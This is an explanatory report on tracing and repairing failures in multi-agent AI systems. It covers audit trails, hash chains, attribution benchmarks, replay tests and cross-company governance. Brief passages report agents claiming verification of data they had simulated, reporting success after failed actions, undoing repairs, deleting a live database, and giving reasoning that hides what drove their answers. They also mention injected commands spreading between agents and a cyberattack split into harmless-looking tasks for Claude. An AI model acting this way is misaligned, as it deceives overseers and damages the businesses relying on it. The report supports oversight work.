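OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol did best, and ten of the other models had downloadable weights, so the averages are weak evidence about other leading models. The percentages also include errors with no known fix. The researchers had demonstrated a fix for 57 of the errors. Among those that GPT-6.1-sol attempted, it completed 54% of recoveries with a plan. Twelve of the 57 were never corrected by any model.

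An agent can finish its task and still leave the damage in place. In one group of tasks, Dokme and colleagues found that 40 of 84 successful runs did not correct the original error, and some left a duplicate payment. Even when the researchers' own software corrected the error before the agent continued, the agent undid the correction at least once in 20 of 180 runs.

The researchers traced 30 runs step by step. In nine, the wrong action itself made repair impossible, so only a checkpoint before that action could have helped. In 14 others, the error could still be fixed at the end.

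Each test used a single agent, with no second agent that might notice the error or spread it. But the results suggest a sensible division of work for the retailer. A person who understands the failure writes the repair plan, and an agent can carry out the steps that are easy to reverse. The person then checks the forecast, stock target, order and payment directly, and again the next day in case an agent has changed them back.

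## Keeping an audit trail and tracing a failure to its cause

A good repair plan requires finding the mistake that started the failure. If the retailer cancels the order for 105,000 units without discovering that the forecasting agent misread a chart, the agent may misread the next one too. An audit trail is a lasting, ordered record of who did what, on whose authority and with what information. Attribution means working out which agent, step or person caused an outcome and who is responsible for it.

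### What each entry should contain

| Field | Content | Why an auditor needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent instance | Role, running copy, and versions of the model and instructions | A fault may affect only one copy or version |
| Responsible person | A named employee | Somebody has to answer questions and approve repairs |
| Authority | The permission or approval behind the action | An agent that broke a rule needs a different remedy from one that followed a bad rule |
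| Input | A copy of what the agent received | The input itself may have been wrong |
| Interpretation | The values or instructions the agent took from the input | The agent may have misread a correct input |
| Action | The exact message, order or change | Summaries can leave out the harmful detail |
| Result | What the tool or recipient returned | An agent may report success after an action fails |
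| Time | When the action began and ended | The company needs a save point from before the error |
| Entries relied on | The numbers of earlier entries | The auditor can trace an error back to its source and forward to its effects |

Each copy of an agent needs its own identifier and credentials, because several copies with the same role, such as "payments agent", may be running at once. If two copies share a password, the bank's records won't show which of them paid an invoice. A sub-agent's log entry should also name the agent that started it.

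The software between the agents and their tools should write the audit trail entries, because an agent that keeps its own records could leave something out. Only the interpretation has to come from the agent.

### Three entries that reveal the misreading

Three entries are enough to trace the retailer's wrong order to its source:

| Field | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent instance | Forecasting, copy 1 | Planning, copy 1 | Purchasing, copy 2 |
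| Responsible person | Head of forecasting | Warehouse manager | Head buyer |
| Authority | May write forecasts | May set stock targets | May order to meet stock targets |
| Input | Sales chart labelled "10.5K units" | Forecast of 105,000 | Stock target of 105,000 |
| Interpretation | **"105K units"** | Demand is 105,000 | 105,000 units needed |
| Action | Saves a forecast of 105,000 | Raises the target and reserves space | Sends a rush order for 105,000 |
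| Result | Forecast saved | Target saved, space reserved | Supplier accepts |
| Time | 9:00:05 | 9:00:40 | 9:01:15 |
| Entries relied on | None (outside report) | 1 | 2 |

An auditor who starts from the order can follow the last row back to entry 1, where the interpretation doesn't match the chart. In the other two entries, the interpretation matches the input, so the planning and purchasing agents passed on the error without adding their own.

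If the retailer had stored only the agents' outputs, the auditor would find 105,000 everywhere and no sign of a mistake. The retailer should also store a copy of the chart instead of a link to it, since somebody might replace the report later.

### Which fields help most

Experiments confirm that recording inputs helps trace failures. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, compiled 220 failures from three agent systems into a benchmark called TraceElephant. An agent that could search the full records found the step that caused the failure 30% of the time, compared with 17% when it had only the outputs.

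Zhu and Pu (2026), in *TelemetrySuffBench*, removed one kind of information at a time. In their simulated workflows, one component chose a reference to the wrong record, such as an outdated version, and a later component followed the reference correctly. Five language models then tried to find the faulty step:

| Information in the record | Faulty step found (range across models) |
|---|---|
| Everything | 40–100% |
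| Everything except which reference each component chose | 0% |
| Everything except what the references pointed to | 9–66% |
| Only identities, choices, what the references pointed to, and the final check | 86–100% |
| The same, without identities | 6–62% |

A short record with the right fields worked about as well as the full record for four of the five models, and much better for the fifth, Qwen 3.7 Max. The zero is partly a product of the design, because without the choices, runs with faults in different places looked identical and the models could only guess.

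### Joining the records of separate agents

Each agent may keep its own log, so the retailer needs shared identifiers to connect the logs. One number identifies the whole job, such as restocking a product in June, and each log entry within that job has its own number. When an agent passes on work, it sends both numbers, and the next agent includes them in its own entry. The supplier's agent could do the same if the order included the numbers, but the companies would have to agree to share the records.

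Files need these numbers too. The planning agent might read a saved forecast days later without receiving any message, and only a number stored in the file would connect the entry for reading the forecast to the entry for saving it. An entry may also need several references. The payments agent relies on both an order and an invoice, so recording only the latest message would leave out one of them.

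OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for recording what software does, has a similar structure. A trace covers the whole job, and each operation within it is a span. OpenInference, which builds on OpenTelemetry, adds fields for language model calls, document searches and tool calls. In 2025, OpenTelemetry's fields for AI agents were still officially in development, and storing the text of messages was optional. A company should therefore record which version it uses and check whether its settings save the inputs.

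Zhu and Pu also tested records limited to basic fields from these two standards. The models recognised almost every failed run but found the faulty step at most 0.5% of the time. Zhu and Pu deliberately used a narrow set of fields, so the result doesn't mean the standards are unsuitable. But a company that keeps only event names, tools and error statuses will probably be able to tell that a run failed but not where.

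### Detecting changes with a hash chain

The auditor also has to know whether anyone has altered the entries. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and if the function is good, nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same fingerprint. In a hash chain, software calculates each fingerprint from the new entry and the previous fingerprint, so every fingerprint depends on all the earlier entries.

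Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, but simple arithmetic can illustrate the idea. In this example, an entry's fingerprint is the remainder after multiplying the previous fingerprint by 31, adding the quantity in the entry, and dividing by 997. The first entry uses 0 as the previous fingerprint. Entry 1's fingerprint is 315, so the sum for entry 2 is 31 × 315 + 105,000 = 114,765, which gives a fingerprint of 110.

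| Entry | Quantity | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after changing entry 1 to 10,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Forecast | 105,000 | 315 | 530 |
| 2. Stock target | 105,000 | 110 | 793 |
| 3. Order | 105,000 | 734 | 970 |

If somebody tries to hide the misreading by changing the forecast in entry 1 to 10,500, the entry no longer matches its stored fingerprint of 315. If they replace the fingerprint with 530, entry 2 no longer matches, and so on to the end of the chain.

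Someone with full access could recalculate the whole chain. To guard against this, the retailer can send the latest fingerprint to its outside accountants every hour. The accountants would still have 734, while the altered chain would end in 970. They could also use their copy to detect the removal of the last few entries, which could otherwise go unnoticed because the shorter chain is still valid.

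A hash chain can't show that an entry was false when it was written. In one run that Wang and colleagues examined, an agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported that it had verified the gyms. A hash chain would have preserved that report unchanged. It also can't reveal an action that nobody recorded, because it covers only existing entries. To find missing entries, the retailer has to compare the trail with outside records, such as bank statements and suppliers' invoices.

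### Why attribution fails

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines a decisive error as one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, and chooses the earliest if there are several. Correcting the forecast, the stock target or the order would have spared the retailer the unwanted goods, so the decisive error is the forecast, the earliest of the three.

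The researchers used the definition to label 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems, a collection called Who&When. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labeling them, or about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

Attribution sometimes fails because the record is incomplete. Who&When contains the agents' outputs but not all of their inputs, and Chen and colleagues estimate that at least 21% of its failures can't be reliably attributed for this reason. At the retailer, an auditor without the original chart could not tell whether the agent had misread it or the chart itself was wrong.

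Even with a complete record, the decisive error can be hard to find. *DeFA* (2026), a paper about an attribution method of the same name, describes agents that had to count the films appearing in two rankings. One agent retrieved the correct table at step 12, but another overlooked *Demon Slayer* in it at step 16, and the count at step 19 was five films instead of six. Finding the error meant comparing the table with what the second agent had taken from it.

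Some failures have no single decisive error. Suppose the retailer has $10,000 left in its monthly budget. One agent wastes $15,000 on unwanted stock and another pays a $12,000 invoice twice. Correcting either mistake alone would still leave the retailer over budget, so neither is decisive under the definition. Such cases may be common. Wang and colleagues found a second, independent fault that contributed to the failure in 34 of 95 runs. *AgentEval* (2026) reports that, in tests of another method, 41% of the wrong attributions came from runs in which independent failures met at one step.

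Researchers also disagree about which error to call decisive. Chen and colleagues do not call an error decisive while an agent assigned to check for it can still catch it. If the retailer had told its planning agent to question unusual forecasts, Chen and colleagues would attribute the failure to the planning agent, while Zhang and colleagues would still attribute it to the forecasting agent. *AgentRx* (2026) gives a similar example from Who&When, in which the labelled error came early but the managing agent recovered from it.

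Both answers can be useful, since the retailer might want to improve how it reads charts and how it checks forecasts. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 289 cases that allows for several expert perspectives on each failure.

Another possible attribution error is blaming an agent for a fault in the surrounding software. Wang and colleagues found that in 25 of the 58 Who&When failures from one system, the model provider's content filter had stopped the managing agent and the software had then issued a final answer that no agent wrote. The benchmark's labels attribute 21 of these failures to other agents. An audit trail therefore needs entries for the software that runs the agents as well as for the agents.

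Finding the cause also doesn't establish who is responsible for the failure. The forecasting agent misread the chart, but a person decided to let it forecast without a check against the sales database. The retailer should find out who made that decision and what they knew, which is why the entries record a responsible person and the authority used.

### How accurately software finds the cause

Automatic attribution has improved considerably since 2025. The best methods Zhang and colleagues tested that year identified the right agent about half the time and the right step about one time in seven. The 2026 results below come from *DeFA*, except those on TraceElephant, which come from Chen and colleagues.

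| Test | Year | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When | 2026 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| TraceElephant, with replay | 2026 | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Who&When Pro (inserted errors) | 2026 | 85.4% | 80.3% |

Better models account for little of the improvement on the Who&When benchmark. When a 2026 model read the whole log at once and named the step that caused the failure, it was right only 17.9% of the time. The same model was right 52.7% of the time with a method that works out which earlier information each step used, picks out suspicious steps, and traces how their effects spread before choosing one. Without the information about how errors spread, accuracy fell to 40.2%.

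The same method found the right step in only 17.2% of long Who&When runs, those with 33 to 130 steps. The retailer's agents take 280 actions an hour, so searching even one hour of their records without following references would be harder.

High scores on Who&When Pro should be interpreted with caution. The benchmark's creators inserted one error into each successful run and kept only the runs that then failed (*ReCast*, 2026). This makes the cause certain, but also easier to find. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a simple program on the words and characters in each step. It found 90.9% of the inserted errors but only 27.1% of the natural ones in TraceElephant.

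Part of the gap may come from clues left by inserting the errors. The program still found 86.8% of the inserted errors after the researchers masked the meaningful words. On agent frameworks it had not seen in training, it was right 49.0% of the time, compared with 49.4% for always choosing the last step. Guo, Long and Zhang (2026) also found in *BLADE* that one field in the logs gave away the inserted error in 636 of 811 runs, and they removed that field before their own tests.

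These methods are therefore better for deciding where a person should look first than for assigning blame. On 126 natural failures, the program by Duan and colleagues ranked the right step first 37% of the time and in its top three 78% of the time. The runs averaged only about nine steps, so picking three at random would have included the right one 35% of the time.

### Replaying a run with one step changed

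A more direct way to test a suspected cause is to correct it and run the agents again. The retailer could do this as follows:

1. Restore a copy of the system from before the forecast, with simulated versions of the supplier, bank and carrier so that nobody receives a real order.
2. Let the agents continue without any change, to check that the failure happens again.
3. Restore the copy again, replace 105,000 with 10,500 in the forecast, and let the agents continue.
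4. Repeat both versions, perhaps 20 times each, because agents can respond differently to the same input.

If the agents place the wrong order in 19 of the 20 unchanged runs and in none of the corrected ones, the forecast almost certainly caused it. If they place that order in only six of the unchanged runs, chance also played a part, and the retailer should look for another check that usually stops the error.

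The copy has to come from before the error changed anything else. If the retailer corrected the forecast but left the stock target at 105,000, the purchasing agent might still place the large order, which would make it look as if the forecast wasn't the cause.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that researchers should run counterfactual tests instead of asking a language model to imagine the result. They also show that a replay can differ from the original run even when the restored data matches the saved data exactly. They restored 24 saved states of a test environment in which tools failed at random. The copies behaved differently from the original in 9 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 cases when they failed 20% of the time.

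The saved data did not include the current position in the computer's sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original run. Comparing the copies with one another or comparing final scores would have missed the problem, because the copies all behaved alike and the scores were the same in every case. A company should therefore compare an unchanged replay with the original run, step by step. The test used fixed instructions instead of a language model, and a language model could introduce further variation.

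Replay can also separate causes within one agent. *CARE* (2026) describes a system for customer-service agents that varies the model, the instructions and the tools separately. If the cause remains unclear, the system labels the failure as having several causes or an unknown cause. The retailer could give the same chart to another model, then give the original model a sharper image of it, before deciding whether to change the model or the image.

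Replay has so far improved automatic attribution only modestly. In Chen and colleagues' tests, it raised the share of correctly identified steps from 30.3% to 33.3%, though their method replayed only one step at a time. Replay may be more useful to an auditor who already has good reason to suspect a particular step.

### Tracing a claim through old logs

Older logs may have no references between entries, but an auditor can often reconstruct them. At the retailer, the auditor would start with the wrong order and search for earlier appearances of 105,000. For each one, they would check whether the number was already in the agent's input. The trail ends at the first entry where the number is in the agent's output but not its input, which in this case is the entry for the chart.

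Searching for the number alone would miss some of the effects, because the payment is for $210,000 and the booking lists trucks instead of units. An agent can depend on a claim without repeating it, which Xie and colleagues allow for in their definition of adoption. The auditor should therefore ask whether the carrier would have reserved so many trucks for 10,500 units. Asking this question also identifies which later actions need repair.

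Guo and colleagues automated much of this process. Their software links each step to at most two likely sources, then judges whether the agent used them faithfully, misread them, passed on an existing error or repaired one. Using the links alone gave mixed results compared with reading the whole log at once. Adding the judgements raised the share of correctly identified steps by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points. Tracing a failure therefore requires checking what each agent did with its information as well as where that information came from.

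### Stated reasoning as evidence

An agent's explanation of an action may not give the real reason for it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints to test questions and examined the cases where a hint had changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in only 39%. Newer models may differ, but an auditor cannot tell from the text alone whether an explanation is complete. An agent's actions can also contradict its reasoning, as happened in 43 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined.

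Auditors should therefore treat an explanation as a claim to test. The interpretation "105K units" is useful because anyone can compare it with the chart. If the forecasting agent had written that a summer promotion raised demand, the auditor could check whether the promotion took place, but confirming this would not prove that the promotion had influenced the forecast. Rerunning the forecast without the promotion information would give better evidence.

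### Private data in the logs

A log that stores every input will include customers' addresses, bank details and sometimes passwords. It may also contain access tokens, which would make it as dangerous as the stray token that let an agent delete PocketOS's database. The retailer should remove credentials before writing each entry, since auditors can see which account an agent used without having a working password.

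Removing all content would make the records nearly useless. When Zhu and Pu blanked out the content of TraceElephant's logs, none of the five models found any of the responsible steps, whereas they found 10% to 24% of them when the content was available. The retailer can keep quantities, product codes and interpretations in the main trail and put personal details in a separate record that few people can open.

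A hash chain makes deletion harder, because removing a customer's address from an old entry would break the chain. If the entry contains only a fingerprint of text stored elsewhere, the retailer can delete the text and leave the chain intact. It should add a long random value to the text before calculating the fingerprint, and delete that value along with the text. Otherwise someone could recover a phone number by calculating the fingerprint of every possible number until one matched. Legal duties may also affect how long the retailer has to keep its logs.

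### Searching records that are too long to read

Even at one minute per entry, reading the records of one eight-hour day would take more than 37 hours. Following references reduces the work, since the wrong forecast led to only about ten actions, but someone first has to notice a problem and know where to start.

Language models can help by searching the logs, summarising them and listing suspicious entries. This can be cheap. Guo and colleagues estimate that running their software on 1,228 failures cost about $1.90 in total. It identified the right agent 67% of the time and the right step 58% of the time, averaged over five collections of natural and inserted errors.

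A summary can leave out the step that caused a failure. *DeFA* divides long runs into sections, summarises them, and gives the final judge the full text of only a shortlist of steps. In 16.8% of the Who&When runs, the shortlist omitted the step labelled as the cause, so the judge could not choose it. Dividing the runs still improved accuracy overall, from 44.6% to 52.7%.

Search tools may also name a cause when the evidence is insufficient. Zhu and Pu created pairs of records that looked identical but had faults in different places, so the only correct answer was that the cause could not be determined. On the more detailed of these records, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max named a single cause every time, GPT-5.5 did so 87.5% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 12.5%. Telling the models to rule out other explanations before naming a cause reduced the rate to 38.9% for GPT-5.5 and zero for Claude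 Opus 5, but made no difference to the other two. The instruction also made some models more likely to give up on cases they could have solved.

The retailer should therefore require the tool to cite every entry it relies on by number and to list other possible causes. The auditor can then open those entries and compare each input with the agent's interpretation. For the wrong order, this would take a few minutes, because the chart and the misread label are both in entry 1.

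## Overseeing agents that belong to different organisations

The retailer's auditor can trace the wrong order to the misread chart because the retailer owns all three log entries. But the supplier and the carrier keep their own records and control their own agents, so the retailer has to arrange their help before anything goes wrong.

### Three tiers of governance

In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues divide multi-agent systems into three tiers by the rules that any two interacting agents are certain to share. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations follow shared rules that they agreed among themselves or accepted from a platform. In an open environment, nobody governs the whole system.

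| | Singular governance | Federated governance | Open environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see the record | The organisation sees all of it | Each organisation sees its own part and whatever the rules make others share | Each organisation sees only its own part |
| Who can stop an agent | The organisation | The agent's owner, and sometimes the platform | Only the agent's owner |
| Who answers for harm | The organisation, through a named person | Whoever the agreement makes responsible | The agent's owner, if anyone can find them |

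The retailer's system spans more than one governance tier. Its own five agents are under singular governance, and the supplier's agent is under federated governance if the purchase contract includes rules for agents. The carrier works for the supplier, so the retailer may have no agreement with it.

Reid and colleagues write that an organisation enters a tier by choosing to operate there, but they warn that a system built for human customers or suppliers changes when one of them starts using an agent. If the supplier replaced a sales clerk with an agent, the retailer's system would gain an agent that the retailer does not govern and did not decide to add. A contract can require suppliers to disclose their agents, but the retailer would have trouble detecting an undisclosed one.

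### The wrong order in three sets of records

After the forecasting agent misreads the chart, each company's record of the order for 105,000 units looks normal:

| Company | What its record shows | What it can't see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | An order, a matching invoice and a payment | How the other two companies checked the order | Its own five agents |
| Supplier | A valid order from a known customer | The sales chart and the retailer's stock | Its sales agent and the shipment |
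| Carrier | A valid booking from a known customer | The forecast and the retailer's order | Its booking agent and the trucks |

An audit of the supplier's agent or the carrier's agent would find nothing wrong, since each did what a genuine customer asked.

The supplier does have a record of the retailer's past orders, so it could spot an order for ten times the usual quantity without seeing the retailer's sales data. But the supplier earns more from a large order, and its agent's job is to accept valid orders, so the retailer can't count on the supplier to check.

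Stopping the chain is slow as well. Suppose the retailer discovers the mistake at 10 a.m. and halts its own agents. The carrier's customer is the supplier, so the carrier may refuse a cancellation from the retailer, and the request then has to go through the supplier. If each company needs two hours to find someone with the authority to act, the supplier stops its agent at noon and the carrier stops its agent at 2 p.m. In the meantime, the supplier's agent has taken 80 more actions and the carrier's has taken 160. Only a few of these would concern the wrong order, but they could include sending the trucks.

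### Failures under shared rules

Companies can misunderstand each other even when their agents use the same form. Suppose the retailer counts single bottles as units and the supplier counts cases of 12. A correct order for 10,500 units would then bring 126,000 bottles, a worse error than the misread chart. Both companies' records would show 10,500, so comparing them would not reveal the error. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend that the agreement define terms such as "unit".

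A change in an agent's authority may also reach the agent too late. Reid and colleagues describe a purchasing agent that has permission to spend $20,000 on server hardware. During several days of negotiation, the buyer notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. Inside one company, staff could cancel the purchase, but here the seller may already have set the goods aside, and the buyer has to use the marketplace's dispute process.

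One remedy is for both agents to confirm the terms in a fixed format before the deal becomes binding. This would give the buyer's software a last chance to check the agent's authority. But it would not stop the order for 105,000 units, because both agents would confirm the same wrong quantity.

Malicious instructions can also spread between companies. An attacker hides a command in text that agents read, and an agent that obeys it may pass it on to agents at partner companies. Reid and colleagues cite a study that found 506 attempts to plant such commands over 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Each company might notice only one odd request and consider it too minor to investigate.

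Some failures under shared rules begin without any error. Suppose thousands of shoppers use agents to find the cheapest energy company. When one company cuts its price slightly, all the agents switch to it. When it raises the price to cope with the demand, they all switch to the next company. Every agent does its job, but the market swings back and forth. Something similar can happen with sellers. A study cited by Reid and colleagues found that after petrol stations in Germany adopted pricing software, margins rose by roughly 36% in areas with two or three competitors, although the programs had no way to communicate. Only someone who can see many companies' actions together would notice either pattern.

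### When nobody governs the whole

If the retailer let its purchasing agent look for cheaper suppliers on the internet, the agent would be working in an open environment. The agent might find a seller with 40 excellent reviews, all written by agents that belong to the seller. This is a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many, and it is easy where nobody checks identities. Security researchers traced Moltbook's more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, an average of about 88 agents per person.

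Agents can also pick up faults from the public tools they often connect to, such as currency converters or product comparisons. If somebody tampers with one of these tools, the fault reaches the many companies that use it, even if they have never dealt with each other. AI may also have written the tool. Reid and colleagues cite research by Britain's AI Security Institute on tools that use MCP, a common standard for connecting agents to software. The share of these tools with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later.

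Nobody can stop such a failure everywhere. An operator can halt its own marketplace, but the wrong data may already be in several others. Reid and colleagues point out that no organisation has brought the operators together to plan a joint halt. It is also unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it interrupted everybody's business.

They advise companies to treat every unknown agent as a possible attacker and to limit their potential losses. The retailer could cap spending at $2,000 for each new supplier. But one fraudster posing as 50 suppliers could still take $100,000, so the retailer also needs a cap on its total spending with new suppliers. For ordinary stock, it is probably better to keep the purchasing agent out of this tier by restricting it to a list of approved suppliers.

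### What a contract has to provide

For the suppliers it already knows, the retailer can put most of the necessary powers in a contract:

| Term | What the companies agree | Effect on the order for 105,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| Shared identifiers | Every order, invoice and booking carries the same job number, and every agent has an identifier linked to a person at its company | All three companies can quickly find what depends on the order |
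| Quantity limit | An order for more than three times the usual quantity is not binding until a named buyer confirms it | The supplier's software holds the order |
| Cancellation period | The retailer can cancel within 24 hours at no charge | The retailer avoids a fee of $18,900 |
| Notice of incidents | A company that finds an error tells every affected partner within an hour | The carrier hears before the trucks leave |
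| Right to pause | Any of the companies can freeze a single job, and the others' software confirms the freeze within five minutes | The goods and trucks stay where they are |
| Duty to keep logs | Each company keeps its entries for an agreed period and shares the relevant ones after an incident | An auditor can follow the order through all three companies |

The quantity limit is the most valuable of these terms because it applies before the supplier acts on an order. It also works when the retailer's checks have failed, since the supplier's software applies it to the supplier's own records. It would still allow an order for 12,500 units, so the retailer has to catch small errors itself.

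The right to pause should cover one job at a time. A company that could freeze all of a partner's work might do so by mistake, or to gain an advantage in a dispute. The contract should also make whoever requests a pause pay for the delay if there was no error. The charge has to be modest, or staff will hesitate to request a pause when they suspect an error.

These terms have to apply to the carrier too. The retailer can require the supplier to include them in its contract with the carrier, and to let the retailer contact the carrier directly in an emergency. In the earlier example, direct contact would save the two hours the request spent with the supplier.

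Each company should also sign its log entries with a cryptographic mark that only it can produce. A company can't later deny having made an entry it signed, which is useful when two records disagree. Reid and colleagues note that a signature does not prove that the logged action happened.

### Rules set by a platform

A platform can impose such terms on thousands of companies at once. It can reject messages in the wrong format, suspend an agent, and look for patterns across participants. Suppose ten retailers rely on the same flawed market report and each orders 20% too much. No order would exceed its retailer's limit, but the platform could see that all ten rose at the same time.

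A platform still needs the right to undo a transaction, as the Singapore court case *Quoine v B2C2* illustrates. In April 2017, the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine changed some passwords but did not update one of its trading programs, so the program stopped placing orders. Few orders were left when Quoine's software began closing other customers' positions, and it bought from a program run by a trading firm, B2C2, at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day. In 2020, Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled that Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2, because its terms described completed orders as irreversible. These were conventional programs, but a marketplace for AI agents with similar terms could face the same problem.

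### What EU law requires

Many of the duties in the European Union's 2024 AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and electricity supply. Systems for ordering stock are not listed as high-risk, so those duties would probably not apply to the retailer's agents, however expensive their mistakes.

Suppose instead that three companies used the seven agents to manage an electricity supply, in a way that made them high-risk. Four articles would be particularly relevant:

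| Article | Duty | Where the duty ends |
|---|---|---|
| 12 (record-keeping) | The system must be able to record events automatically | At the events of that system |
| 14 (human oversight) | People must be able to understand the system, override it and stop it | At the controls of that system |
| 26 (duties of deployers, the organisations that use a system) | The deployer must assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months | At the logs under the deployer's control |
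| 73 (serious incidents) | The provider, usually the developer, must report serious incidents to a national authority | At the authority, with no duty in this article to warn other companies in the chain |

The EU has postponed most of these duties because, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. Articles 12, 14 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as lifts. A system already in use by the relevant date is generally covered only if its design later changes significantly, but public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

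The duty to report incidents applies earlier, from 2 August 2026, according to *Article 73*, the Future of Life Institute's annotated copy of the provision. But the rules that define which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so the reporting duty probably has little practical effect before then.

Even when the duty to report applies, reports will come too late to stop a cascade. According to the law firm Jones Walker (2025), the deadlines range from 2 to 15 days, depending on the incident. In 15 days, a system like the retailer's takes about 100,000 actions. The reports are more useful for helping authorities and other companies prevent future failures.

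Article 25 of the Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the companies that supply its components, such as the underlying model. The amendment added fines for breaking this rule. But a trading partner's agent is not a component, so the rule would not require an agreement between, for example, a power company and a customer whose agent buys electricity from it.

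### Whether the law reaches failures between systems

Lawmakers wrote these duties for one system at a time. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, argue that the draft guidance on Article 73 has a loophole because it assumes that each incident is a single event caused by a single system. They cite the German petrol prices, which rose without a fault in any one program. They also mention a cyberattack in which the attackers split their work into harmless-looking tasks for Anthropic's Claude, none of which would clearly have counted as a reportable incident on its own.

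The Act's wording is somewhat broader than this suggests. It defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of "an AI system" that "directly or indirectly" leads to certain kinds of serious harm. The definition could therefore cover a cascade that starts with an identifiable error, for example if one company's agent misreads a chart and this eventually causes a power cut. In practice, the agent's provider might never learn of the agent's part in the power cut, because the harm appeared in another company's system.

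The European Commission's draft guidance (2025) describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, a definition that fits less well when no agent malfunctions. If every agent responds to a price as its owner intended, and the combined response overloads the grid, no agent has deviated. The draft also confirms that the Act does not require incidents below the "serious" threshold to be reported, so most near misses need not be reported.

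Fernández Ashman and colleagues want the guidance to explicitly mention interactions between systems and to let outsiders and whistleblowers report incidents. This would help, though guidance can only explain the duty, not extend it. They expected the guidance to become binding in August 2026, but Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed it as a draft after the July amendment.

Regulators may at least be able to combine the records afterwards. The amendment allows the AI Office, part of the European Commission, to order companies to preserve documents and give access to their AI systems. This power covers only the systems the office supervises.

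### Official guidance from Singapore and the Five Eyes

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has more detailed advice for companies that use agents. Its voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* states that people must remain accountable but that continuous oversight of every agent is "impractical at scale".

The framework recommends human approval checkpoints for high-stakes or irreversible actions, and regular audits of whether the oversight still works. It also asks companies to manage agents' identities, keep their actions traceable and define the responsibilities of outside vendors, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. Reid and colleagues cite the framework for a more specific kind of record, in which software labels each piece of data with its origin and keeps that label as the data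 passes between agents. If the supplier received the order with a label pointing to the retailer's forecast, its staff would know which number to check.

Singapore's IMDA updated its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in May 2026 after feedback from more than 60 companies. MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026) lists new guidance on automation bias, agents' identities, changes to agents, and monitoring agents that use outside services. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the update also covers multi-agent systems and third-party agents.

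The cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* in 2026. Reid and colleagues recommend this guidance, alongside the January version of Singapore's framework, for governing single agents. A company needs such governance in place before it connects its agents to anyone else's, because a contract that requires each agent to have its own identity is useless if the company's agents share a password.

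Neither document can require a foreign supplier to keep logs or answer a request to pause. In November 2026, the UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight and the disclosure of risks and incidents.

### The case for shared registries, logs and incident reports

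Separate contracts become unmanageable as more companies connect their agents. Fifty companies that all trade with one another would need 1,225 agreements, but each could join a single shared scheme instead. Such a scheme could have three parts:

- A registry would list each agent's identifier, its owner and an emergency contact. A company that received a strange order could find out whom to call and whether the agent still had permission to place it.
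- A shared log would connect the companies' records, so that an auditor could follow an error across borders.
- An incident service would let a company warn others. If one retailer reported that a particular model misreads "10.5K" on charts, the others could test their own agents before making the same mistake.

Incident reports may be the most neglected part. Public databases mainly contain failures that made the news, such as an agent deleting a live database. Reid and colleagues found no collection of the subtler failures that companies discover internally, which are the most likely to resemble the retailer's.

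Shared identity for agents already exists in payments. In January 2026, Mastercard launched a payment service for agents in Australia that lets the shop and the banks see that an agent made the purchase. There is nothing similar for agents in general. Reid and colleagues compare this gap to the one filled by Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free certificates for secure websites. They suggest that a government-funded standards body could do the same for agents, but none has taken on that role.

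### Objections to shared infrastructure

Companies have good reason to keep their logs private. A supplier's records reveal its prices and customers, and competitors who could read one another's orders might find it easier to keep prices high. Each company could keep its own entries, put only their fingerprints and job numbers in the shared log, and open the relevant entries to an auditor after an incident. The shared log would still reveal how often two companies trade, so access to it should be limited too. Companies can share some information without exposing customers. In a 2025 trial organised by the payment network Swift, 13 banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data.

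The cost would burden small companies most. A carrier with five trucks may not have anyone who can maintain signed logs, and software from different vendors may not work together. The scheme could require only an identifier and an emergency contact from small companies, and full logs from companies whose agents handle large orders.

Whoever runs the registry could put a company out of business by removing its agents, and an operator that also sells goods might be tempted to do this to a competitor. Companies would need a right to appeal, and an operator with no stake in the market would be safer than a large retailer or AI developer.

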